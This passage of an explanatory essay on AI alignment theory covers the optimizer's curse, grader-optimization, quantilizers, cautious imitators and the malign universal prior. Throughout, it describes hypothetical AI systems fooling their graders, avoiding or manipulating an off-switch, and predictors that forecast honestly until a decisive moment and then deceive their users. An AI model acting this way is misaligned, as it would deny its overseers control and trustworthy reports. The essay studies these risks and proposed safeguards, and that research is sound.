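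The most concrete attempt at an answer used the example of the billion-dollar company. A specialised program might earn a billion dollars by trading shares. But if the company had to sell a real product in an established industry, the commenter argued, the AI would need to outwit its competitors, and could then easily realise that it could outwit humans in general. This is plausible, but the AI could realise this without acting on it, as Thorstad's bank example shows. The commenter also admitted that nobody knows where the threshold is. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help to locate it, because checking a proof involves none of the things that make founding a company or curing cancer risky.

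## Whether the evaluation of plans must withstand every plan

Lean can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis no matter how strange the search that found it was, because it accepts only valid steps. An agent that scores every plan for acting in the world and carries out the one with the highest score needs a grader nearly as reliable as Lean. The grader is whatever assigns the scores, which could be a utility function, a learned model or a panel of people.

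Overrating a bad plan is a much more serious error than underrating a good one. Underrating a good plan does little harm as long as some other good plan gets a high score. But if a single bad plan scores higher than every good one, argmax search will choose it, even if the grader scores every other plan correctly. The agent with ten actions and twenty steps had 10^1,048,575 policies to compare. A grader that misjudges one policy in a trillion trillion would still misjudge about 10^1,048,551 of them.

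### How far the winner is overrated

Choosing the plan with the highest score favours plans whose scores are too high, even when the grader has no bias. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. In it, W is the highest-scoring plan, B is the plan that is really best, and each plan's score is assumed to be right on average.

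1. W's score − W's value ≥ W's score − B's value, because no plan is worth more than B.
2. W's score − B's value ≥ B's score − B's value, because no plan scores higher than W.
3. The last difference averages zero, so the first averages zero or more.

The size of the effect depends on how many plans the agent compares and on how common large errors are. Suppose that every plan is worth exactly 0 and that the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's score is then pure error, and on average it comes to:

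| Plans compared | Normal errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 62 |

With normal errors, the winner's score grows slowly, roughly as the square root of twice the natural logarithm of the number of plans. Even so, the best of 10^1,048,575 policies would be overrated by about 2,200 standard deviations. The last column uses a symmetric Pareto distribution, in which an error twice as large is eight times rarer, so comparing a thousand times as many plans makes the winner's error ten times larger.

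The effect is smaller when the scores share errors or the plans differ in real value. Shared errors are common. If a company compares several ways to develop one oil field and overestimates how much oil is there, every score rises together, so the mistake doesn't favour any plan. Real differences between the plans also help, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in their simulation of three plans. When all three have the same value, the plan with the highest score is overrated by 0.85 on average. When they are worth −1, 0 and 1, it is overrated by 0.54, not the 0.22 given in the original paper, and the best plan has the highest score 73% of the time.

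### From disappointment to harm

If every plan is worth 0, picking the most overrated one does no damage. The agent gets less than it expected, but no other plan would have been better. The optimizer's curse causes harm only if some plans are both bad and hard to score.

Yudkowsky uses the term "Goodhart's Curse" for what happens when a powerful agent optimises an imperfect measure of our values. The article *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten actions. Five are each worth 10, and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The other five are each worth −20, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100. The highest score among the good actions will be about 12.3. Each bad action has a 37% chance of beating that, so at least one of them does about 90% of the time. The agent therefore usually picks an action worth −20, with a score that averages around 96. This happens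 even though nobody tried to deceive the grader and its scores are right on average for every action.

According to the same article, nobody has convincingly set out when optimising a flawed measure leads to bad results, and if true value and score are correlated and jointly normal, picking the highest score is still the best way to get a high value. Suppose that both the values and the errors of a million plans are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring plan scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4, which is less than its score but far better than a typical plan. With the power-law errors instead, the top plan nearly always wins because of its error, and its true value averages close to 0, so searching a million plans achieves almost nothing.

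The argument that search breaks graders depends on the largest errors, which are usually the ones we know least about. Even if a grader has been accurate on ten thousand ordinary plans, we know little about how wrong it can be on one plan in 10^20.

Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy. Instead of taking scores at face value, the agent combines each one with a prior and picks the plan with the highest posterior average. Suppose that, before looking at the scores, the agent expects values to average 0 with a standard deviation of 10. For normal distributions it should multiply each score by

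prior variance / (prior variance + error variance).

A score of 12.3 with an error of 2 becomes 11.8, while a score of 96 with an error of 100 becomes about 1. The agent now picks a good action. Ben-Haim asks where the agent is supposed to get these distributions. If the agent wrongly believes that the second group's errors are 5 rather than 100, the score of 96 falls only to 77 and the agent picks the bad action again. *Goodhart's Curse* points out that a wide search would tend to find the plans whose errors are most badly underestimated.

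Uncertainty about values has a similar weakness. In one of the article's examples, programmers define human values with a formula that refers to human brains. A young AI knows little about brains, so it treats people's warnings as evidence and behaves cautiously. Later it scans a brain in detail and finds that, under the formula, the best outcome is feeding everyone heroin. It now knows everything the formula refers to, so people shouting "stop!" tell it nothing new, and it no longer has the uncertainty that kept the mistake in the formula from causing harm.

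### The child who wants a good rating

Turner wrote three essays about this problem in 2022. He imagines an AI with two parts: an actor that proposes plans for making diamonds, and a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. Suppose training works perfectly and the actor's only goal is to get high scores. If some plan would make the grader wrongly predict an enormous number of diamonds, the actor will prefer that plan even if it produces none. Turner calls this grader-optimization. An agent like AIXI that scores every possible plan with a fixed utility function has the same problem, because those plans include ones the function wrongly scores highly.

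The grader can be a calculation inside the AI, such as a calculation of what Einstein would think of a plan after considering it for a while. It doesn't have to be a device that the AI could tamper with, and tampering is a separate problem.

He illustrates the distinction with a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school, and returns to the example in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*. She can make the boy care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would *rate* as working hard and behaving well. At first, the two versions of the boy act alike. Then the one who wants good ratings gets better at predicting them. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans involving him slightly too high, so the boy starts spending time near the gym. Much later, with superhuman intelligence, he finds that making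 a bizarre sequence of scribbles on a blackboard, with his head tilted at 63 degrees, would make his model of his mother return a rating of ten million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The version who values hard work has no reason to look for such a plan.

Making the grader wiser may not be enough. Turner considers a panel of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years on each plan, and argues that at least one of the many plans would impair the panel and make it write down a huge score. A commenter answered that he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself, then return an error if he still didn't feel safe looking at the plan. This policy is sensible because underrating a plan does little harm. It fails only if some plan looks safe to examine but isn't, though one such plan is enough for Turner's argument. Turner estimated a 95% chance that we will fail to train a grader that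 is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about a 90% chance even if the grader is reasonably smarter.

Turner also noticed that simple goals don't seem to help. A grader for planting flowers or petting dogs looks as easy to fool as a grader for human values, if the search covers plans in the real world. One exception is a grader that gives 1 to a single plan, such as sitting in a certain chair and chewing gum in a certain way, and 0 to everything else. No plan can fool this grader, but its designer has to know the chosen plan beforehand.

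### Searches that nobody should run

Turner's deeper complaint is that the design sets its own parts against each other, since the actor tries to trick the grader while the grader tries not to be tricked. He takes the point from Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle. According to Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, an advanced AI should be designed so that it and its operators never come into conflict.

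If an AI has an off-switch, the designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard it. The same order applies to cutting the AI off from the internet. That precaution is worth taking, just as a nuclear plant has a concrete shell in case the core melts down, but the core isn't supposed to melt. If the main safeguard is that a search for escape routes will find none, the designers are relying on having thought of everything a possibly superhuman search could find. Even if they have, they have wasted computing power on a search they didn't want to succeed, which Arbital compares to building a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast.

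Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes two ways to comply. Either the AI's aims in some area are good enough that we wouldn't mind its search succeeding, or the AI doesn't search in that area at all.

Both are hard, because useful searches contain unwanted ones. A capable enough search for ways to fetch coffee will include ways to avoid being switched off before the coffee is fetched. If we add a term to the utility function that makes the AI want to have an off-switch, it may then want nobody to press the switch. If we make it want the switch pressed whenever people want that, it may try to influence what people want. If we make it want to shut down once someone has pressed the switch, it may build a second AI to fetch the coffee. An AI that never thinks about the switch would have to omit the switch from its model of the world, even though the switch exists. Arbital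 calls how to follow the principle an open problem.

This makes it more useful for testing a design than for producing one. It does give a reason to be suspicious of the actor-and-grader design, which creates a search for the grader's mistakes even if no other part of the AI is aimed at anything harmful.

### Whether values avoid the problem

In response, Turner proposes an agent that values diamonds directly. He describes a person's values as thousands of small influences on decisions, which he calls shards. Someone who likes candy might reach for it when they see it, plan a trip to buy some when hungry, and salivate when they hear the word. If they stopped salivating at the word, they would still like candy. They have no internal "candy value" to maximise, and a search for whatever most stimulated the brain circuits behind these habits would probably find something that had little to do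 with candy.

An agent like this can still use its values to compare plans, but it can also think about its own thinking. Suppose it considers simulating a superintelligence that would convince it that some useless plan makes diamonds. It predicts that running the simulation would lead to few diamonds, so it doesn't run it. Turner concludes that only designs that maximise a grader's output, or search all plans for the highest score, need a grader that withstands every plan. In other designs, values guide the search instead of being its target.

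Turner accepts that such agents can make mistakes. A commenter on his *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* suggested that the hard-working boy might trace his distraction to the state of his brain, ask a friend to operate on it, and die. Turner agreed that the boy could make that mistake, but said he wouldn't be looking for mistakes, while the boy who wants good ratings would.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted the warning about graders but asked what the alternative was and whether it was any safer. We would still have to give the boy the right values, and Shah asked why the boy wouldn't end up valuing *challenging* work instead, enrolling in harder and harder courses while his grades got worse. The same problem could arise with diamonds. If trainers mistake a picture of a diamond for a real one and reward an AI for it, they may teach it to value pictures. If they reward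 the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", the AI may later fill the universe with quartz.

Turner had also pointed out that people usually consider two or three plans rather than all of them. Shah replied that we would still have to ask how the agent came up with those few. They might resemble plans that people have tried before, which would be safer for a while, but eventually we will want new ones. They might come from a safe subset, but then somebody has to specify the subset. They might come from the agent's values, which could be subtly wrong. Or perhaps nothing selected them very strongly, in which case the agent probably isn't very capable.

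Some arithmetic supports Shah. Suppose a plan has 20 parts, with five options for each, and its score is the sum of its parts' scores. An agent that improves one part at a time compares only five options at a time and scores only 100 in total. But if the errors in the scores are independent and normal, and every option is really worth the same, the finished plan is overrated by 5.2 standard deviations on average. That is more than if the agent had picked the best of a million complete plans, so a series of small choices can add up to a very strong search.

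Turner's sketch of an agent that values diamonds works similarly. The agent generates five changes to its current plan, accepts one if it predicts that the change will lead to more diamonds, and repeats until it finds no further improvement. Shah thought this looked like an ordinary grader-optimizer. Turner disagreed, because the agent doesn't choose its changes to fool its diamond value. Whether that difference would hold in a real system depends on how well the system can predict which thoughts will mislead it, and the sketch leaves that prediction to the world model.

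Turner's main reply to Shah was that the two designs fail differently. An actor that perfectly pursues the output of a well-meaning grader still doesn't produce diamonds, while an agent that really values diamonds does. Shah answered that a grader doesn't have to be perfect if the agent can't exploit the errors that remain. He added that an agent with wrong values optimises hard for the wrong thing, so its lack of internal conflict doesn't protect us. From the trainers' point of view, an AI that fills the universe with quartz has found an error in the definition of diamonds, just as one that fools a grader has.

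Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for AI safety, made much the same point. He compared diamonds as the programmer understands them with diamonds as the grader or the AI understands them. He argued that the conflict is still present in Turner's preferred design, but hidden. He thought Turner had really shown that *simple, fixed* graders fail when the range of plans is huge. A grader might instead match each plan against a billion patterns, including some for things like sketchiness, and keep learning. Removing a few patterns would hardly change its evaluations.

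After talking to Byrnes, Turner blamed much of the apparent disagreement on his own unclear writing. He clarified that grader-optimization means trying mainly or only to increase the grader's output. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader without optimizing for its output. With this definition, the argument is sound but much narrower, because it rules out one kind of motive and leaves open whether training can reliably produce a better one.

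Another commenter doubted that the better motive would last. They argued that as people mature, they study their habits, work out what those habits are for and pursue that purpose directly. A kind person might condense "don't kill", "cheer people up" and "be a good friend" into utilitarianism, and end up doing terrible things for the greater good. A superintelligent AI might finish this process, turning its scattered values into one utility function and maximising it. Someone replied that even philosophical people rarely do this, because their existing values steer them away from it. Evidence about humans is hard to apply here, since the objection concerns agents that can revise themselves far more thoroughly than we can.

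In his 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith responds to the view of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that current training methods will give AIs alien motives. He argues that such an AI can still be safe if it follows instructions safely on the inputs that matter. This is a much lower standard than withstanding every plan, because most plans will never come up. But the inputs that come up depend partly on the AI. If it searches widely for ways to carry out its instructions, it will expose its motives to options that nobody would otherwise have presented to it.

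### Searching less hard

If a strong search finds the grader's worst errors, one response is to search less. An agent could pick at random from all plans that pass some threshold, but Turner worries that most of these plans might still involve building a dangerous superintelligence. In the discussion of *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, one participant objects that milder optimisation weakens the optimizer's curse without removing it, and asks for a finite limit on how far things can go wrong.

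In 2016, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design that provides such a limit, called a quantilizer. It starts from a distribution over plans that we already trust, such as those a competent person might come up with. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top fraction q and draws one at random in proportion to its original probability.

1. The trusted distribution gives a plan x the probability p(x).
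2. The plans that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q, so it chooses x with probability p(x)/q if it kept x, and 0 otherwise.
3. Its expected harm, Σ (its probability of x) × (harm from x), is therefore at most (1/q) × Σ p(x) × (harm from x), as long as harm is never negative.

The last sum is the expected harm from using the trusted distribution without any search. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer is at most 100 times as harmful on average. If one in a million of the trusted plans would cause a catastrophe, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. The chance is that high only if every catastrophic plan is in the top 1%.

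The proof doesn't depend on the grader, so the bound holds however badly the grader fails. Argmax search over the same plans has no such bound, because a single catastrophic plan with the highest score would make catastrophe certain. The quantilizer also benefits a good deal from the search. If scores are normally distributed, the average plan in the top 1% scores 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Drawing 100 plans and taking the best one gives an average of 2.5, with the same limit on harm, since the harm from the chosen plan can't exceed the total harm from all 100.

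Repeated use weakens the guarantee. Over a thousand independent decisions, the 1-in-10,000 risk per decision adds up to almost 10%. The guarantee is weaker still if the agent quantilizes each action separately. Over 20 steps with q = 0.01, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to 100^20, or 10^40, times as likely as the trusted distribution does, so the bound is useful only if the agent draws entire plans.

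The choice of distribution matters even more. Hardly any of Bensinger's randomly drawn plans work, so to get one that does, we must set q to about the total weight of the successful plans. The lethal plans among these are alone enough to raise the limit on harm to at least Bensinger's lethal share, which could be almost 1. Human plans are far less dangerous on average. But if only one in a trillion human plans for fast brain emulation would succeed, q must also be around one in a trillion, and the guarantee allows a trillion times the ordinary amount of harm. Quantilizers are therefore most convincing for tasks that people can already do reasonably often, where moderate selection is enough.

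### Staying close to an imitator

Nobody can write down the distribution of plans a trusted person would come up with, so a developer would have to train a model to imitate it. Developers of language models do something similar. They first train a model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward, with a penalty for straying from the original model's behaviour. The usual measure of straying is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of log2 of the ratio of the new model's probability for an output to the original's.

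A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of log2(100), or about 6.6 bits, from its trusted distribution. A model that only has to keep its KL divergence below 6.6 bits gives a much weaker guarantee, because all of that divergence can come from making one kind of outcome more likely. It could cause a catastrophe about 38% of the time, even if that catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted distribution.

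The problem is worse when the original model is only an imitator, as Michael Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell showed in 2024 in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. They used an ideal imitator that predicts a trusted person's actions the way Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence, and their argument relies mainly on dominance.

1. The imitator's mixture contains a hypothesis on which the person behaves just as the imitator expects until some event E, and does B from then on.
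2. As long as E has never happened, this hypothesis predicts as well as the whole mixture, so no amount of observation reduces its weight. The weight is about 2^(−length), where the length is the number of bits needed to describe E and B, plus a constant that depends on the universal machine.
3. Once E happens, the imitator must give B at least that share of the probability for the rest of the agent's life.
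4. Switching to B therefore adds no more than that number of bits to the KL divergence, however many actions B involves.

If it takes 50 bits to describe E and 100 to describe B, the agent can do B for a billion actions with a total penalty of about 150 bits, ignoring the constant. The real person might find B appalling and never do it, but the imitator has no data on what the person does after E. The dogmatic prior made AIXI do nothing through the same trick.

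B can also be the behaviour that earns the most reward. "Find the actions with the highest reward and take them" is a short description if the reward function is short, although no computer could follow it perfectly. Because the penalty favours simple behaviour, it can favour ruthless optimisation. More training data doesn't solve the problem, because there will always be simple events that have never happened before. Cohen and his co-authors prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly over time than any computable function that increases without limit.

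Language models aren't ideal Bayesian imitators, and the researchers thought that systems in 2024 were too weak to show this exact failure. But they fine-tuned a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it for how positive the student's replies sounded, and judged from the results that the theory was plausibly relevant in practice. The theorem shows that a small KL divergence from an imitator isn't enough for safety, but not that a given model will find a harmful B or that real networks give simple hypotheses nearly as much weight as the universal prior does.

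Their proposed alternative is a cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the person for help with the remaining probability. If the set includes an accurate hypothesis, on which the person would never do B after E, then B gets a probability of zero even if another hypothesis predicts it. This works only if the accurate hypothesis stays in the set, and nobody has an efficient way to run the method on the full range of programs. After an unfamiliar event, when the hypotheses disagree most, the imitator will also spend much of its time asking the person what to do.

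## Whether the ideal predictor can be trusted

Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell designed their cautious imitator to guard against hypotheses that predict well until some event and then go wrong. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described a possible source of such hypotheses in a 2016 blog post. Some of the shortest programs that fit our data might contain intelligent beings who predict it correctly so that they can mislead us later, at an important moment. If he is right, the universal prior is malign, and Solomonoff induction is unsafe even when used only for forecasting.

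*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example of a forecast that someone could have reason to corrupt. People give a predictor a long record from a sensor and ask it to predict what a person would write after thinking for a year in a sealed room. The answer then influences what they do.

### How a program could contain an adversary

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains Christiano's argument with the example of predicting what someone will type next. A program could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning. The program that simulates the universe may be the shortest, because the universe's starting conditions may be simpler than the Earth's and a long running time doesn't reduce a program's weight. A program could also simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours.

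A seemingly wasteful detour can make a program shorter. Xu imagines a version of Python in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write nearly any program is then to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and add a single command that runs it. If another universe is simpler than ours, running that universe might be a similar shortcut.

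In outline, the argument is:

1. Very simple rules can produce a rich world. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes could specify these rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way to read output from the grid.
2. Some of the inhabitants discover that their physics is simple. They infer that a program which runs their world has a fair amount of weight in the universal prior.
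3. The program needs a rule for reading its output, such as printing the state of one cell at regular intervals. The inhabitants work out which rules are shortest and take control of the cells in question.
4. Some of them want to influence other universes. They look for people who use a universal prior to make important decisions, choose one of these users at random, and make the cells show what that user's sensor would record.
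5. If they happen to choose our user, their output matches our data, so updating doesn't remove the hypothesis.
6. When the important decision comes, they show the answer that suits them. It might lead the user to build an AI that shares their goals.

One objection is that a program which predicts correctly and then switches must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. Hypothesis B in the 0101 example, for instance, needed 4 extra bits to switch from alternating to printing 1s. Xu replies that the inhabitants decide to deceive the user as a result of living in that world and thinking about their situation, so the program needs no extra code for the switch.

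### Comparing the lengths

An honest program has to describe the user's universe and the location of the user's sensor in it, while a malign program has to describe the reasoners' universe and the output rule. The malign program also depends on the reasoners choosing the right user. A lower chance of that has the same effect as a longer program, so a chance of 1 in 1,024 is equivalent to 10 extra bits.

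Suppose the honest hypothesis needs 1,000 bits in total and the malign one needs 980. The malign hypothesis then starts with 2^20, or about a million, times as much weight. Each observation that both predict with the same probability multiplies both weights by the same number, so these observations never change the ratio. If the malign hypothesis needed 1,020 bits instead, it would have about a millionth of the honest one's weight and little effect on the predictions.

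The malign program could save bits on the sensor's location. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, points out that under the universal prior, observations could just as well come from inside a star or a random dust cloud. The honest program has to rule out all such places. The reasoners only consider places where someone makes decisions, so they have far fewer to choose from.

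This saving is roughly 199 bits. The honest program needs about 268 bits to pick out one cubic metre of the observable universe. The reasoners would need about 49 bits to pick out one square metre of the Earth's surface and, if a million planets had suitable users, another 20 to choose the planet, for a total of 69. If describing the reasoners' universe took 16 bytes (128 bits), the malign program would be about 70 bits shorter than the honest one, other things being equal. But Xu thinks the description could need anywhere from 10 to 1,000 bytes, and at 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits) the honest program would be much shorter.

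Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, object that this comparison leaves out a competing program. If the reasoners can draw important places at random, that program could make the same draw without simulating any reasoners.

| Hypothesis | What it has to specify |
|---|---|
| Honest | The user's universe, then one sensor among all the places in it |
| Direct draw | What makes a place important, then one important place |
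| Malign | The reasoners' universe and output rule, then one important place |

The direct draw shortens the description of location by as much as the malign hypothesis does, and it involves no motive to deceive anyone. Cohen and Hutter think it is much simpler than the malign hypothesis, which needs reasoners who are not only intelligent but also take up a resource-intensive project whose success they can never check.

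Christiano had answered a similar point in the comments on Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), arguing that part of a program can be longer than the whole, since a short program can calculate a much longer one and then run it. A 128-bit universe might produce minds that understand what an important decision is, while defining "important decision" directly might take thousands of bits. The argument is logically correct, but it doesn't show that the malign program is shorter. If only one simple universe in a million produces beings who take up the project, specifying such a universe takes about 20 more bits.

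Cohen and Hutter also argue that if the malign explanation were the simplest, we should believe it ourselves. Wyeth used to have much the same intuition but changed his mind. We know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is a physical thing inside it, so we aren't surprised that a predictor's data come from a sensor on an inhabited planet. Solomonoff induction doesn't have this knowledge built in, so it can assign too much probability to a hypothesis that explains the sensor's location.

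Wyeth still lists many conditions that the reasoners' universe would have to meet. It must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early (because very late moments can take many bits to specify), and contain enough computing power for the simulations. Its inhabitants must also care a lot about influencing other universes. He now thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but guesses that the universal prior isn't malign "in practice". That seems reasonable, because the result depends on a small difference between two lengths that nobody can calculate.

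### Why a low total error is not enough

The regret bound still holds if the prior is malign. The predictor's total log loss can exceed that of the 1,000-bit honest program by at most 1,000 bits. But at the decisive moment the honest program has only about a millionth of the weight, so the predictor gives the true answer a probability of about one in a million. This mistake adds about 20 bits of loss, so the bound allows 50 such mistakes.

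When the true answer arrives, it refutes the malign hypothesis and the forecasts improve. Over a billion observations, the average loss from this one mistake is negligible, which is good enough for someone who makes many small bets. But a low average loss doesn't help someone who acted on the wrong forecast and can't undo the action.

The same issue came up in the comments on Wyeth's post. One commenter trusted a version of Solomonoff induction with limits on program length and running time, because a similar bound applies to it. Another replied that a program with goals of its own could predict correctly for as long as it chose before making a false prediction. It could also lie about what would happen if the user took a certain action. If the lie deterred the user from taking that action, no observation would correct it, just as AIXI never learns about a lever it doesn't pull.

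Time helps a little. Wyeth argues that moments with short descriptions must eventually become rare, so a predictor that has passed enough of them without interference should learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation. But he expects this to happen so slowly that the possibility of interference could influence the predictor for many years, especially around important decisions.

### Whether the reasoners could do it, and would want to

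Simulating other universes takes computing power that the reasoners could use for something else. Xu thinks they may consider it worthwhile, because the amount needed is roughly fixed and there are many universes to influence. Christiano, in a passage quoted in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, imagines them devoting only a tiny fraction of their energies to it. His example of such a fraction is a billion billion years of effort by a civilisation far more sophisticated than ours.

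Nostalgebraist's *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) raises a more fundamental objection. The reasoners live in a computable universe, so they can't compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses it. At best they can simulate users of some computable approximation, and nobody has shown that they could use what they learn to steer the real prior.

Timing is also a problem. A good approximation would run the reasoners' universe, so their simulation of the user would contain a simulation of themselves. Each layer runs more slowly than the one around it. By the time the inner copy reached the moment when the user reads the output, the reasoners would be long past that moment and could no longer change what they showed.

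A commenter replied that people often anticipate their rivals without simulating them in full. A chess program can play well even if it assumes that moves far ahead will be random. nostalgebraist answered that small errors sometimes change the behaviour of a whole system. For example, a thin layer of slow air around an aircraft wing strongly affects the forces on the wing, and a theory that leaves it out gets those forces badly wrong. Neither side had a formal model to settle whether the malign prior is a case like this.

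The objection is strongest against the last step of the argument, because the reasoners must foresee how the user will react in order to choose a useful lie. It is weaker against the earlier steps, because nothing in the sensor's record depends on an uncomputable prior until the user first consults the predictor, so the reasoners could still match the record up to that point. Even if their lie then did them no good, the user would still get a false answer.

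Rivalry between groups of reasoners might also stop them. If a hundred groups want a hundred different answers, their influence could cancel out, and they might foresee this and not try. Xu replies that weights fall so steeply with program length that one simple universe may dominate a given decision. Even if a hundred groups had equal weight, each could try with 1% probability and gain, on average, a hundredth of the benefit. Rivalry also affects the reasoners' motives more than the user's safety, because an answer chosen by a random winner is no more trustworthy than one chosen by a group that always wins.

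nostalgebraist adds that the reasoners may need to predict things too. If they want to be able to trust a universal prior themselves, and expect others to reason as they do, they have a motive to leave it alone. But this restraint has to be nearly universal to protect anyone. Inhabitants of a simple universe who have no use for such a predictor lose nothing by corrupting it.

Users might also protect themselves through their choice of universal machine. According to Xu, the reasoners would concentrate on users whose machine makes the reasoners' own universe short to describe. A user could instead let precise details of history determine the machine, so that predicting the choice would require a simulation that takes a very large amount of computation. Xu notes that this might not be too demanding for everyone. A 20-bit lead is also fragile, because switching machines can easily change the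 difference between two programs' lengths by more than that, so a universal prior could be malign on one machine and harmless on another.

### Predictors with limited time

nostalgebraist argues that any predictor designed for practical use would favour fast programs, and that a program which has to simulate galaxies before it can say anything useful is extremely slow. Suppose each doubling of the running time costs a program one bit. One that takes 2^100 times as many steps as its rival then loses 100 bits, which wipes out a 20-bit lead.

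However, this penalty also applies to an accurate simulation of our universe. Another commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out that a time limit usually rules out our universe as a hypothesis. The remaining programs are efficient shortcuts, and one of them might be a general-purpose predictor with aims of its own. An adversary could then arise without a second universe, but Christiano's reasons for expecting one would no longer apply.

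Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thinks the original problem survives as well. In a review of Xu's post, she argues that it threatens any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses refer directly to its own inputs and outputs. For the problem to arise, the AI only has to work out in general terms what sort of beings would simulate it and what they would want. It doesn't have to simulate other universes in detail.

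Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the same case with a story about a superintelligent oracle. Humanity is in a dispute with neighbouring aliens and asks the oracle whether the president will later approve of going to war, or of giving in to the aliens' demands. War would turn out better on any ordinary calculation. But the oracle reasons that it is probably in a simulation, because civilisations elsewhere could create millions of short simulations of moments like this one with few resources. It also reasons that most simulators would have values closer to the aliens' than to ours, and would show it an approving president only if humanity gave in. It therefore predicts approval for giving in, and the real humans give in and lose their territory.

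Matolcsi thinks the humans' biggest mistake was to ask for a probability when they cared about expected value. Suppose the oracle puts the chance of being in a simulation at 99.9%, but the decision matters a million times more in the real world. The real case then has a weight of 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, compared with about 1 for the simulation, so the humans should act on what would happen in the real case. A commenter on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* similarly says that malign hypotheses are a sign that we haven't correctly specified what we want from the predictor.

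This deals with the story if the oracle can give separate forecasts for the two cases and someone can say how much more the real one matters. It would not help against a hypothesis that gives a false account of the real case. Matolcsi himself doubts that any of this matters for real AI systems in the near or medium term.

Even if Christiano is wrong about the reasoners, the mixture contains hypotheses that match the truth until a given decision and then diverge from it. A system that makes irreversible decisions therefore needs protection at each decision as well as a limit on its total error.

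### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, offer one form of protection, which became the model for the cautious imitator. Their system takes over a person's job while the person remains available to answer questions. Like the cautious imitator, it gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in a plausible set assigns to it, and it asks the person with the remaining probability. To choose the set, it updates its hypotheses using only the actions the person chose, and ranks them by posterior weight. It then keeps each hypothesis whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it.

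Suppose α is 0.1 and four hypotheses have weights of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%. The imitator keeps the second because 30/90 is above 0.1, but drops the third because 9/99 is just below it. If the first hypothesis gives the person a 0.9 probability of turning left and 0.1 of turning right, and the second gives 0.2 and 0.8, the imitator turns left with probability 0.2, turns right with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.7.

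As long as the true hypothesis is among those it keeps, the imitator never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the person would. It may also ask the person, who may then choose that action. If the person would take an action with probability p and the imitator asks with probability θ, the action's total probability is at most p + θp. At any one decision, then, no action can be more than twice as likely as it would be if the person were choosing, a limit the regret bound does not provide.

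Over many decisions, these small increases can multiply. If the imitator has a 1% chance of asking at each of 1,000 steps, a particular course of events could become up to 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, times as likely as with the person in charge. The guarantee therefore improves as questions become rarer, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator does ask less often over time. They also prove that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge remains unlikely with the imitator, provided that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. This bound is weak because it shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the event's probability with the person in charge.

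All of this requires the true hypothesis to be included at the start and to stay among the leading ones. If its prior weight is w, the probability that it always stays is at least 1 − α/w. In the example with 980 and 1,000 bits, suppose that early training removes every hypothesis except the malign one and the honest one, which has a millionth of the weight. Setting α to one in a billion then gives the honest hypothesis at least a 99.9% chance of always staying in the set. If α were one in a thousand, the imitator would immediately discard the honest hypothesis and would follow the malign one when it deviated, without asking for help.

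Nobody knows the weight of the true hypothesis in a real case, so choosing α involves guesswork. Cohen argues in his post that the truth can at least be among an imitator's hypotheses, because the imitator can be bigger than the person it models, whereas a predictor of the whole world would have to model a world that contains the predictor itself. Still, the paper says that no computational model will match a real person exactly, and it leaves approximate hypotheses to future work.

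### How many questions

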